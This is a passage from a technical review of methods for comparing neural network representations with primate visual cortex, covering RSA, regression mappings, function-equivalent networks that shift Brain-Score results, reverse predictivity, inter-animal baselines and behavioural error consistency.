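A network with weights $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, but its hidden activity is $Ah$ instead of $h$.

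Suppose the hidden layer has two units, and three images produce the patterns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). If the output is the sum of the two units, it is 0, 1 and 2 for the three images. Now let $A$ multiply the first unit by 4. The patterns become (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). The first unit's readout weight, which is its weight in the output, falls from 1 to 1/4, so the outputs are still 0, 1 and 2. The distances between the patterns have changed:

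| Pair of images | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 4 |
| First and third | 2 | 2 |
| Second and third | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The first image was closest to the second in the original network but is closest to the third in the changed version. RSA with Euclidean distances gives a correlation of −0.16 between the two versions, so they look unrelated even though they give the same output for every input.

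Regression without a penalty can't detect the change. If a neuron's response is $3h_1 - h_2$, then $0.75h_1' - h_2'$ predicts it equally well, where $h_1'$ and $h_2'$ are the new values. Regression is arguably the better measure here than RSA, because both networks extract the same two features and add them up, and differ only in that one represents a feature on a larger scale. Most people would call that the same computation, so a low RSA score doesn't prove that two computations differ.

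Regression has the opposite weakness, because units that the readout ignores can raise a network's score. A brain area might have two neurons, one responding to an object's category and the other to the background, with responses that are independent and equally strong. A network that only names objects might have a single hidden unit, for the category. A mapping from that unit predicts the first neuron perfectly and the second not at all, so it explains half of the variance. If the network also had a hidden unit that responded to the background but had a readout weight of zero, the mapping would explain all of the variance, and the network's outputs would be the same. If the animal uses backgrounds to recognise objects, the network would then appear to explain this part of the animal's vision without using backgrounds itself.

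Ordinary training would not build such a unit. When the readout weight is zero, the unit has no effect on the error, so the error gradient for its incoming weights is also zero. The unit could still be left over from an earlier task or from the random starting weights. Even untrained networks predict neural responses better than chance.

### How much freedom the task leaves

Braun and colleagues worked out every solution that a two-layer linear network can have for a given training set. They then asked how much the hidden activity could vary if the network also had to keep something small:

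| What the network keeps as small as possible, besides its training error | How free its hidden geometry is |
|---|---|
| Nothing | almost completely free |
| The overall map from input to output, $W_2W_1$ | almost completely free |
| Its hidden activity and readout weights | fixed by the training data, up to rotation |
| All its weights | fixed by the training data, up to rotation |

To show how much the first kind can vary, they chose weights that made the hidden patterns form an elephant when plotted as points. The network still solved its task of placing items in a hierarchy. They also changed the activity of a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits, until the patterns for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. This didn't change the predicted class of any training image.

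When Braun and colleagues compared linear networks by regression, the fit depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Networks with free geometry predicted other networks well because they also represented parts of the input that their task didn't need. Broad collections of features had the same advantage in Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations.

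One might expect a network that copes with noisy images, or does well on new ones, to have less freedom. In these linear networks it doesn't, because both abilities depend only on the product $W_2W_1$, which inserting $A$ and its inverse leaves unchanged. Noise in the weights themselves does restrict the network. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is

$$\text{expected error} = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert H \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2\right)$$

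where $H$ holds the hidden activity for all $P$ training images. In the three-image example, the first unit contributes 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum in brackets before the change and 16 + 1/16, or about 16.06, after it. With four times the activity, any slip in the readout weight does four times the damage. Networks that minimise this error belong in the third row of the table, where RSA does reflect the task.

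The strength of real synapses fluctuates, so brains may well be under pressure to use solutions that are robust to weight noise. Even then, a rotation could change what each neuron responds to without changing the distances between activity patterns. In recordings from several species, neural activity drifts over time while behaviour stays stable. Braun and colleagues regard robustness to weight noise as a possible reason for networks and brains to share representations, but say researchers need to justify the link in each case.

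The freedom is at least as great in nonlinear networks. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of changes that leave every output exactly the same. These changes affect the hidden activity in only three ways:

- They add features, for instance through units with a readout weight of zero.
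- They duplicate a feature, with the copies sharing its readout weight.
- They scale a feature up or down.

Wider layers allow more changes to a network's internals that leave its outputs the same. If a network has enough hidden units, and the comparison uses at most one more image than the network has inputs, the network can keep its function and still get an RSA score arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 against any reference, including brain recordings. This result applies to common nonlinearities such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and to a version of RSA based on inner products between activity patterns.

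The number of extra hidden units that is enough to guarantee the full range of scores depends on the number of images. For 62 images, as in the study by Storrs and colleagues, Theiss and colleagues' formula gives 1,890 more units than the smallest equivalent network has, which is a plausible size for a layer. For the 3,200 images in Brain-Score's IT benchmark, it gives about 5.1 million extra units, so large image sets constrain the scores much more. Smaller layers still allow a range of scores, but not necessarily the full one.

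As in the linear case, keeping the weights as small as possible can make the geometry unique, but only under certain conditions. Unused features then disappear, and each remaining feature affects the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the output.

Theiss and colleagues conclude that the contravariance principle can't explain convergence by itself, because a network that grows along with its task may have as much freedom as before. This is compatible with Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, which guarantees partners for a smaller share of a layer's units as the layer grows. If a task needs 600 used units, the theorem guarantees partners for only 6% of the units in a layer of 10,000. The disagreement is about whether trained networks and brains are close to minimal.

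### Steering a trained network

Zero-weight units and duplicates are rather artificial, and they leave the working parts of the network alone. Huang and colleagues looked for alternatives to real trained networks by making many small changes to the weights. They wanted function-equivalent networks, which give nearly the same outputs on a stated set of inputs but differ inside. Their method, Hessian null space continuation, works like this:

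1. Take a trained network with weights $\theta_0$, called the anchor, and a fixed set of probe images. Measure how far the outputs of a network with weights $\theta$ have moved from the anchor's:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

2. Find directions in which the weights can change without affecting $L$ much. For a small change $\delta$ from the anchor, $L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is now the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Directions in which $H$ has a tiny eigenvalue are flat, meaning that the outputs hardly move.

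3. Take a small step along the flat directions. The step can be random, or it can follow the gradient of something the researchers want to raise or lower, after suppressing the part of the gradient that would change the outputs.

4. Take a few ordinary training steps to reduce $L$ again, since the flat directions are only an approximation.

5. Update the flat directions as the weights change, and repeat. If $L$ rises above a set limit, undo the step and try a smaller one.

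A flat direction is a change to a network's weights that barely affects its output. For example, if a single unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, raising one by 1% and lowering the other by 1% changes their product only to 0.9999, while raising both by 1% changes it to 1.0201. The method searches for changes like the first across millions of weights.

In a small recurrent network of 64 units, the method found a clearly different mechanism for the same task. The task was to remember three binary values, which makes eight possible memories. The network originally stored each memory as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same until new input arrives. After a random walk along the flat directions, the fixed points had disappeared, and the network kept each memory in its own region of activity without ever settling. Both versions performed the task with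 over 99.9% accuracy, which is direct evidence that a trained network's outputs don't determine its computation.

The method also works on large vision models. Huang and colleagues adjusted a vision transformer with 22 million weights to make its representations as unlike the original's as possible, as measured by CKA on 512 probe images. The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, and accuracy on ImageNet, whose images were not in the probe set, fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the new network's CKA similarity to the original was lower than that of seven other trained models, and even lower than that of an untrained one. Random weight changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so damage alone doesn't explain the drop in similarity.

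A large drop in CKA could come from changes to only a few strong components. To check for this, Huang and colleagues steered by a different measure, which counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. The resulting network was again less similar to the original than any of the trained models were, but not less similar than the untrained one.

### Moving a Brain-Score without changing the answers

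Huang and colleagues then used the method to change how well a network predicts IT. They ran it twice on the vision transformer at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, once to raise neural predictivity and once to lower it. They couldn't follow the gradient of the official score because its regression is iterative. Instead, they steered the network using a simpler measure, the accuracy of a ridge regression fitted on half of the steering images and tested on the other half. They then calculated the official score for the two resulting networks.

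| Comparison | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard model, on the sites and images used for steering | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 |
| Leaderboard model, on sites and images not used | – | – | 0.039 |
| Smaller vision transformer, on held-out images | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 |
| Seven architectures, without steering | – | – | 0.074 |

Steering could change one network's IT score by more than the gap between the best and worst of seven architectures, while its outputs stayed nearly the same. The version steered upwards scored higher than all seven. Scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed, so the effect was specific to IT.

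The range shrank by about 60% on new sites and images, which suggests that much of the steering had fitted the original recordings. The smaller range, 0.039, is therefore the better estimate of how much the match with IT in general can change. It is still about half the spread between architectures, enough to reorder models whose scores are close.

The outputs were also not exactly the same, and the networks may have changed their top answer on up to 6% of images. The method matches outputs only on the probe images, and agreement can be worse on others, especially unusual ones such as sketches. The work is a preprint from September 2026, with steering results for two models and one set of IT recordings.

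Steering also uses brain data, so the resulting networks are no longer goal-driven models. The experiment shows which scores are possible for a given function, but it doesn't measure how much scores vary between ordinary training runs. To measure that variation, someone would have to train the same architecture many times from different random weights and score each copy.

It isn't clear how much the computation changed when the score did. Brain-Score's regression detects strong features more easily than weak ones, so steering may have raised the score partly by strengthening features that IT neurons also carry, much as $A$ strengthened one unit in the linear example. If so, the score rose while the computation stayed roughly the same. If the computation did change, then networks can give nearly the same answers but compute them differently. Either possibility makes it harder to treat a score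 difference of a few hundredths as evidence about how a network works.

### Why trained networks still look alike

Separately trained networks have a lot in common, even though they are free to differ. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Many dimensions recurred across the networks, and these best matched human functional MRI data. Keeping only the most universal dimensions, fewer than ten per network, hardly reduced each network's similarity to the brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 models and reports that the dimensions they share strongly predict macaque IT activity, recorded with electrodes, and people's judgments of similarity.

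This is some of the best evidence that brain-response matching detects a real similarity between networks and brains. The shared dimensions can't be quirks of one architecture, and the brain is unlikely to match them by accident. But if fewer than ten dimensions account for most of the similarity, and nearly every good network has them, we can learn little from the similarity about the rest of a network's processing. That would also help explain why such different architectures get nearly the same score.

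*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar, even when one model processes images and the other processes text. The paper proposes that all such models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged the measurements behind this claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence, and that taking the best match over many layers also inflates scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data. After the correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared,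 but agreement on each item's nearest neighbours still increased with model size.

That correction is now disputed too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way the correction treats the maximum over layers can make the rise in CKA disappear, and concludes that global convergence is still an open question. Agreement about nearest neighbours is therefore better supported than agreement about the whole geometry. For brains, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that shared representations exist but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong claims of universality.

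Trained networks can converge on similar representations even though Huang and colleagues found that different representations can produce the same outputs, because ordinary training reaches only a small part of the space of solutions. In the memory task, networks trained from different random weights had similar representations, while those of the steered networks varied much more. Yet the steered networks had weights closer to the original network's than the separately trained networks did. The steered networks stayed near where steering had left them after further training, so they were stable solutions that training from random weights seldom finds.

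Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain how training could be so selective. They study deep linear networks, in which almost all solutions have unaligned representations for the reason given by the matrix $A$. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, estimates each change to the weights from a small batch of examples. Its large, noisy steps act roughly as if training minimised

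$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one example, $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. The second term favours solutions with small gradients. For a single unit, the gradient for the incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, and vice versa. If both weights are 1, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If they are 4 and 1/4, it is proportional to 16.06, even though the output is the same. Training therefore prefers the balanced version.

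Ziyin and Chuang prove that two trained linear networks will have the same representation in every pair of layers, apart from rotation and scaling, even if the networks differ in width and depth and see different linear transformations of the same data. The proof also assumes that errors are unrelated to the input, and they identify at least six ways the result can fail. They describe the alignment between real models as fairly weak so far. Still, the proof shows that the training method can make networks converge on the same representation even when the task alone would allow almost any representation.

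The task probably also affects how much networks with the same outputs can differ internally. When Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to sort objects into anywhere from 7 to 100 classes, the share of flat directions fell as the number of classes rose, as the contravariance principle would suggest. The share grew with network width, and it was still large in the smallest network on the hardest task. The researchers note that earlier work on recurrent networks found less variation between separately trained networks as the networks got larger. Larger networks may therefore have more possible solutions, even though training reaches a narrower range of them.

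It is risky to assume that convergence among artificial networks extends to the brain. Nearly all the networks learned by some form of gradient descent, so agreement between two of them may partly reflect how they were trained. A match between the brain and the dimensions that networks share is more informative, because the brain probably learned those dimensions differently, as Raugel and colleagues' results suggest. Gütlin and colleagues' local learning rule also produced good matches, but it still works by reducing prediction error, so it doesn't show what a very different rule would produce.

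## Stricter comparisons, including prediction in both directions

Chen and Bonner found that fewer than ten dimensions account for most of a network's similarity to the brain. The rest of the network's activity could be almost anything with little effect on its neural predictivity.

Suppose that IT carries ten independent features, all equally strong. A network has one unit for each of them and 90 more units for things that don't affect IT, such as watermarks. Given enough images, a linear mapping from the network predicts every neuron perfectly, and it would still do so with 990 irrelevant units instead of 90. In the other direction, the neurons predict ten of the 100 units perfectly and the other 90 not at all, for an average of 10%. With 990 irrelevant units, the average is 1%.

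Reverse predictivity is a score based on this idea. It measures how well recorded neurons predict the activity of a model's units. If $X$ is the table of network activity and $Y$ the table of neural responses, the two mappings are

$$\text{forward: } Y \approx XW, \qquad \text{reverse: } X \approx YV$$

Researchers fit $V$ in the same way as $W$ and test it on held-out images. Forward predictivity is an average over neurons, and reverse predictivity is an average over model units.

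A network can also get a high reverse score just by having few features. If the network in the example had a single unit that represented one of IT's ten features, the neurons would predict that unit perfectly, but the unit would explain only a tenth of the neural variance. A fair comparison needs both scores, because the forward score falls when the network lacks features that the brain has, and the reverse score falls when the brain lacks features that the network has.

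### Predicting a network from IT

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) introduced the measure and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. Their conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques. The monkeys saw 1,320 images of objects and had to tell two objects apart in each of 45 tasks. Eighty people provided behavioural data for comparison. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, on natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. The researchers also used 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings, simplified shapes and artistic variations.

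Networks that predicted IT activity well explained about 50% of its variance, yet many of their units could not be predicted from IT activity. The asymmetry appeared in a vision transformer and three convolutional networks, including AlexNet. As a control, Muzellec and Kar predicted each monkey's neurons from the other's, and this worked about equally well in both directions. They conclude that the asymmetry between networks and brains reflects a real mismatch in representation.

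Muzellec and Kar call the model units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts badly "unique". They compared the best-predicted tenth of units with the worst-predicted tenth, and found that the best-predicted units were better at predicting how accurately people and macaques told the objects apart. Similarly, the IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted best were better at predicting human behaviour.

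This suggests that common units carry more of the information that primates use to recognise objects. The result could also arise because units with a strong, clear signal about the object are easier to predict from neurons and more useful for predicting behaviour, whatever operations produced the signal. The comparison also doesn't show which units the network relies on. To find that out, researchers would have to remove units and see what changes.

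A talk summary, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, reports that increasing a model's capacity or optimising it for a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity. This would be expected if larger networks gain some features that help predict neurons and many more that don't, like the high-dimensional models in Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations. The extra features may also help explain why Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate models were no longer the best match for IT. Training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives, instead of a single task, could improve prediction in both directions.

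Adversarial robustness and the training objective also affected reverse predictivity. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) reports that the gap between the two directions was especially wide for contrastive networks. These self-supervised networks learn to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs.

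Alignment also seems to depend on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two monkeys that saw the same 1,320 images, both passively and while telling objects apart. Alignment was lower during the task, although the researchers had expected it to be higher because the networks were trained to recognise objects. Scores from passive viewing may therefore overstate how well a network matches IT during a task.

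### Whether a few hundred neurons are enough

How hard it is to predict a layer with thousands of units from 288 recording sites depends on how many independent signals the units carry, not on the number of units itself. Reverse predictivity is an average across units, so a random sample of 288 units would have about the same average as the whole layer.

A linear mapping from 288 sites has at most 288 independent signals to work with. If all the units vary equally strongly, the share of their variance that it can explain is at most

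$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{288} \lambda_i}{\sum_{i} \lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is again the variance along the $i$-th strongest principal component. For a layer with 1,000 equally strong components, the limit is about 29%, even if the brain contained every one of the network's features. If the variances instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the limit is about 83%. A reverse score of 20% would be quite good for the first layer and poor for the second. Real sites can't reach either limit, because they are noisy and partly repeat one another.

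The monkey-to-monkey control partly answers this objection. If a network layer were like another monkey's IT, a typical unit in it should be about as easy to predict as a typical neuron in the other monkey. The control uses similarly small and noisy samples, so it is a realistic standard for the reverse score. If the units are harder to predict than the other monkey's neurons, that is evidence that the two differ.

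This result is weaker evidence that the units carry features IT lacks. The control compares two small samples of neurons, which should predict each other about equally well whether or not they cover all of IT. If the electrodes sat in similar parts of IT in both animals, the two samples could predict each other well while both missed features carried by neurons a few millimetres away. A feature missing from IT could also be present in V4, or present in IT in a form that a linear mapping can't extract. It is therefore safer to describe these units as unpredictable from the recorded sites than as absent from the brain.

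Muzellec and Kar's software allows two more checks. According to its PyPI page, *Reverse Predictivity*, it can repeat the analysis with random subsets of neurons. If the reverse score levels off well before all the sites are included, adding more sites of the same kind probably won't help much, but if it is still rising when all are included, the low score partly reflects the small sample. The software can also predict one model from another, so researchers could test how well 288 units from one network predict a second network. A good result would show that 288 signals can be enough for a layer of that size and variety.

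### Steering a network towards two-way alignment

Kostousov and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by changing how a network spreads its activity over different dimensions. They didn't train it on neural data or reward it for a high reverse score. They assumed that the variance of the principal components roughly follows a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it has nearly a third, so activity is spread more evenly. Earlier work had found an exponent near 1 in visual cortex. Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty to the usual contrastive training loss:

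$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta\,|\alpha - \hat{\alpha}|$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}$ is the exponent they wanted and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained a ResNet-50 on a small part of ImageNet, applied the penalty to one late layer, and tested that layer against 168 IT sites with 3,200 images. To combine the two directions, they used a composite score from Muzellec and Kar's work, the harmonic mean:

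$$B = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

where $F$ is the forward and $R$ the reverse explained variance. The harmonic mean penalises lopsided results. A network with scores of 50% and 10% gets 17%, while one with 30% in both directions gets 30%, although their ordinary averages are the same.

In the networks with the steepest spectra, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29% and the composite from about 20% to 31%. The penalty alone doesn't explain the gain, because penalised networks whose exponent stayed close to the original had lower reverse predictivity than the unpenalised network. Forward predictivity seems to have dropped from above 40% to the mid-thirties or slightly below, based on a calculation from the rounded figures. This loss isn't trivial, although Kostousov and colleagues describe it as modest.

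These networks may have become easier to predict without becoming more like the brain. Their effective dimensionality fell as the exponent rose, so there were fewer independent signals to predict from the same 168 sites. The fall in forward predictivity fits this explanation, since a network that compresses its features may lose some that the neurons carry. The composite can't rule it out either, because when one score is much lower than the other, the harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower one, and a large gain there can outweigh a real loss in the higher one.

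The units that IT already predicted best show some evidence of a better match. For the top fifth of units, forward and reverse predictivity became roughly equal at intermediate exponents. With the steepest spectra, the reverse score for these units reached 45% while the forward score fell to 37%. The study covers one architecture and one training method, so it shows that the asymmetry can be reduced, but not yet that reducing it gives a better model of vision.

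### Mappings that align one animal with another

Reverse prediction usually keeps the linear mapping, which critics consider too flexible. There are several stricter ways of matching units with neurons:

- One-to-one matching pairs each neuron with a single unit. Arend, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, reported many such pairs between a deep network and the brain.
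- Soft matching also looks for units and neurons with similar responses, but lets them share partners when the two populations differ in size. With three units and two neurons, for example, each neuron could be matched with one whole unit and half of another.
- Sparse regression still predicts a neuron from a weighted sum, but a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so each neuron depends on few units.

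These methods may be too strict for models, because even two healthy brains could fail to match under them. One person can have up to twice as many neocortical neurons as another, so a complete one-to-one match between two such brains is impossible.

To avoid this, Thobani and colleagues use what they call the inter-animal transform class, the strictest set of functions that maps responses between animals of the same species as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. For example, one-to-one matches are a proper subset of linear mappings. Researchers should then compare a model with an animal using only the mappings needed between animals. They should also map in both directions between model and brain, because it should be possible to predict either of two animals' responses from the other's.

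Nobody can search all possible functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared familiar methods on how well each predicts the same area in another subject and how clearly it separates different areas. They combined these qualities in a silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, the score is 0.75. An overly strict method might give 0.7 and 0.9, for a score of only 0.22, because it makes even matching areas look different. An overly flexible one lowers $b$ by making different areas look alike.

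Thobani and colleagues started with simulated subjects, copies of an AlexNet trained from different random weights on data in a different order. A linear mapping between two copies worked very well for the summed inputs to the units, but only moderately well for the outputs of intermediate layers. The nonlinear function between input and output made the copies diverge, and the next layer's weighted sums made them converge again. They call this zippering, after the way the two sides of a zip part and rejoin.

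Their solution was to undo the nonlinearity in one copy, apply a linear mapping, and reapply the nonlinearity to predict the other copy. This predicted activity and separated layers better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million examples to do the mapping predicted activity barely better than this method and separated layers less well. Soft matching was worse than linear regression at both tasks.

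The ranking of methods was similar in recordings from 31 mice, although the experiment used only 118 stimuli. An approximate version of the zippering method predicted one mouse from the others better than linear regression did, and soft matching again did worst. In human functional MRI, ridge regression did best, and sparse regression lost both accuracy and specificity. Zippering gave no clear advantage there, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the nonlinearity to show.

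Mapping in both directions clearly changed how models ranked. In earlier work, linear regression from model to brain couldn't separate topographic networks, whose training constrains how units are arranged in space, from networks without that constraint. When Thobani and colleagues also predicted the models from human brain activity, the topographic networks with a moderate spatial constraint scored clearly higher. This ranking agreed with earlier one-to-one comparisons and with the arrangement of responses across the cortex, but the gap between models was much larger than with soft matching. Two-way regression also separated two convolutional networks and two transformers more clearly than soft matching did.

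Dimensionality could still partly explain the topographic networks' lead. A spatial constraint can encourage neighbouring units to respond alike and so, like Kostousov and colleagues' penalty, leave fewer independent signals to predict. The separate evidence from the layout of the cortex makes this less worrying, but a comparison with other networks of equal dimensionality would be a better test. Thobani and colleagues say that recording only a sample of neurons may affect results in the brain-to-model direction, and they leave that problem to future work.

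They also argue that accurate prediction and specificity don't inherently conflict. This seems to contradict the trade-off that Avitan and Golan found, but the two studies tested different things. Thobani and colleagues measured specificity by how well a method separates layers or brain areas, while Avitan and Golan measured how often it picks the right model. V1 and IT are very different, whereas two good candidate models of IT may be quite similar, so a method could easily separate the two areas and still pick the wrong model.

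### A pass mark set by other animals

Even with a better mapping, researchers need a standard for how high a model should score. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, by Feather, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Nayebi, proposes that a model should differ from an animal no more than another animal does. In Turing's original test, a machine's behaviour had to pass for a person's. The new version applies that standard to both behaviour and internal activity, though researchers can apply it to a single brain area as a step towards modelling the whole brain.

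The test works like this:

1. Choose a measure of the distance between two sets of responses.
2. Calculate the distances between pairs of animals, and those between the model and each animal.
3. Compare the two groups of distances with a statistical test that makes no assumption about the shape of their distributions.
4. Pass the model if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances aren't systematically larger on average.

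The distances must also be corrected for noise. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest suitable mapping and cite the inter-animal transform class as a guide.

Existing models score much higher against the inter-animal baseline than against a noise ceiling. Feather and colleagues estimate that models reach about 90% of this baseline on common benchmarks for macaque IT and human functional MRI, and they consider one widely used IT dataset reasonably saturated. This is consistent with models explaining about half of the explainable variance. If one monkey's neurons explained 55% of the variance in another's, a network that explained 50% would be at about 90% of the baseline. Models do less well in other areas. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models fall far short of the inter-animal baseline.

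The monkey-to-monkey baseline has the same sampling problem as reverse predictivity. Predictions of one monkey's IT responses from another's use perhaps a hundred or so noisy recording sites, while predictions from a network can use thousands of noise-free units. More complete recordings would probably improve the predictions between monkeys and raise the baseline. A model that reaches today's baseline may therefore do so partly because researchers can record so few neurons.

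The statistical criterion is also easy to meet when there are few animals. Two monkeys give at most two distances between animals, one in each direction, and two between the model and the animals. There are only six ways to assign these four values to two groups of two, so a permutation test can't give a one-sided probability below 1/6. Even a very poor model would therefore show no significant difference at the usual 5% level, and whether it passes would depend entirely on the second half of step 4. A safer test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require evidence that the model is within it.

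Feather and colleagues let researchers choose the distance measure to suit their question, so each measure gives a separate test. The result can depend on this choice, since the best models in Höfling and colleagues' study matched the human baseline by linear prediction but not by RSA. A claim that a model has passed should therefore name the measure. If the measure only tests how well the model predicts neural responses, passing doesn't show whether the model also has features that the neurons lack.

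Comparing brains with each other can also prevent unfair criticism of models. Feather and colleagues use such comparisons to dispute Malhotra and Bowers's criticism of IT predictivity. They argue that it is legitimate for a model to predict IT partly through its processing of backgrounds, because IT neurons carry information about more than an object's category. On this view, a feature counts against a model only if the model relies on it more than another animal's brain would. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires measuring what each feature contributes in both the model and the animals, which an overall predictivity score doesn't do.

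## Matching behaviour as well as neurons

A network can carry a feature that IT neurons also carry without using it to name the object. Neural predictivity counts that feature whether or not the network uses it, but the network's answers depend only on the features it uses. Researchers therefore test behaviour as well. A good model should predict the recordings and also respond to images as people or monkeys do, mistakes included.

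Behaviour is also useful because it reflects the whole visual system instead of a few hundred recording sites, and because researchers can measure it in commercial models whose internal activity outsiders can't see. It can't replace neural data, because systems that give the same answers can compute them differently. Avitan and Golan's recovery test also showed how hard it is to identify even a known model from its choices.

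### From accuracy to shared errors

Accuracy is the crudest behavioural measure. If a person and a network each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly, they may have missed the same 20 or 20 different ones. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) call for predictions for individual images, which is a much stricter test.

One way to compare behaviour is to calculate what share of people name each image correctly, then check whether the model struggles with the same images people do. Averaging over people gives steadier figures but hides how much individuals differ. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that some measures of this kind also rise automatically when people and the model are both accurate.

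Their alternative, error consistency, compares two observers image by image and subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each 80% correct agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

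Each observer fails on 20 images out of 100. They would share four of these failures by chance, and 80% agreement means they share ten. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ, as when a person calls a cat a dog and the network calls it an oven.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as a rate of copying. For two equally accurate observers, a kappa of 0.38 is the agreement they would show if one copied the other on 38% of trials and responded independently on the rest.

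This reading doesn't hold when accuracies differ. Suppose a person names 70% of the images correctly and a network 95%. Even if the person also fails on every image that the network gets wrong, the two agree on only 75% of images. Chance agreement is 68%, so kappa can't exceed 0.22. A low kappa may therefore mean only that the network is better at the task.

Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines reported in earlier work. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. Several people also need to see the same images, or there is no human standard to compare a model with. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, each participant saw different images, so each image had only one human response.

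### How far networks share human errors

Geirhos and colleagues first applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Their most revealing test used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw 1,280 of these images for 200 milliseconds each and chose among 16 categories.

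Error consistency, measured by kappa, averaged 0.331 between two people. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, the recurrent network that led Brain-Score in 2019. AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher than both, at 0.080. The kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the network designed to resemble the brain made very similar errors to an ordinary feedforward one. Across models, error consistency was at most weakly related to any of the Brain-Score measures.

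The networks were less accurate than the people, which would have lowered kappa somewhat. Even so, the result is surprising if CORnet-S's high Brain-Score indicates human-like processing.

Later networks did better. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy, and two surpassed it. Even the best reached only about half the error consistency found between people. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed these data, the gap between people and networks remained, but each network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

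They found the same problem in Brain-Score, which includes error consistency among its behavioural measures. Any model ranked second to tenth could have been the true runner-up, although they had to estimate the intervals because the platform doesn't store the models' individual responses. Behavioural scores account for most of the variation in overall Brain-Scores, so this uncertainty probably affects the main ranking too.

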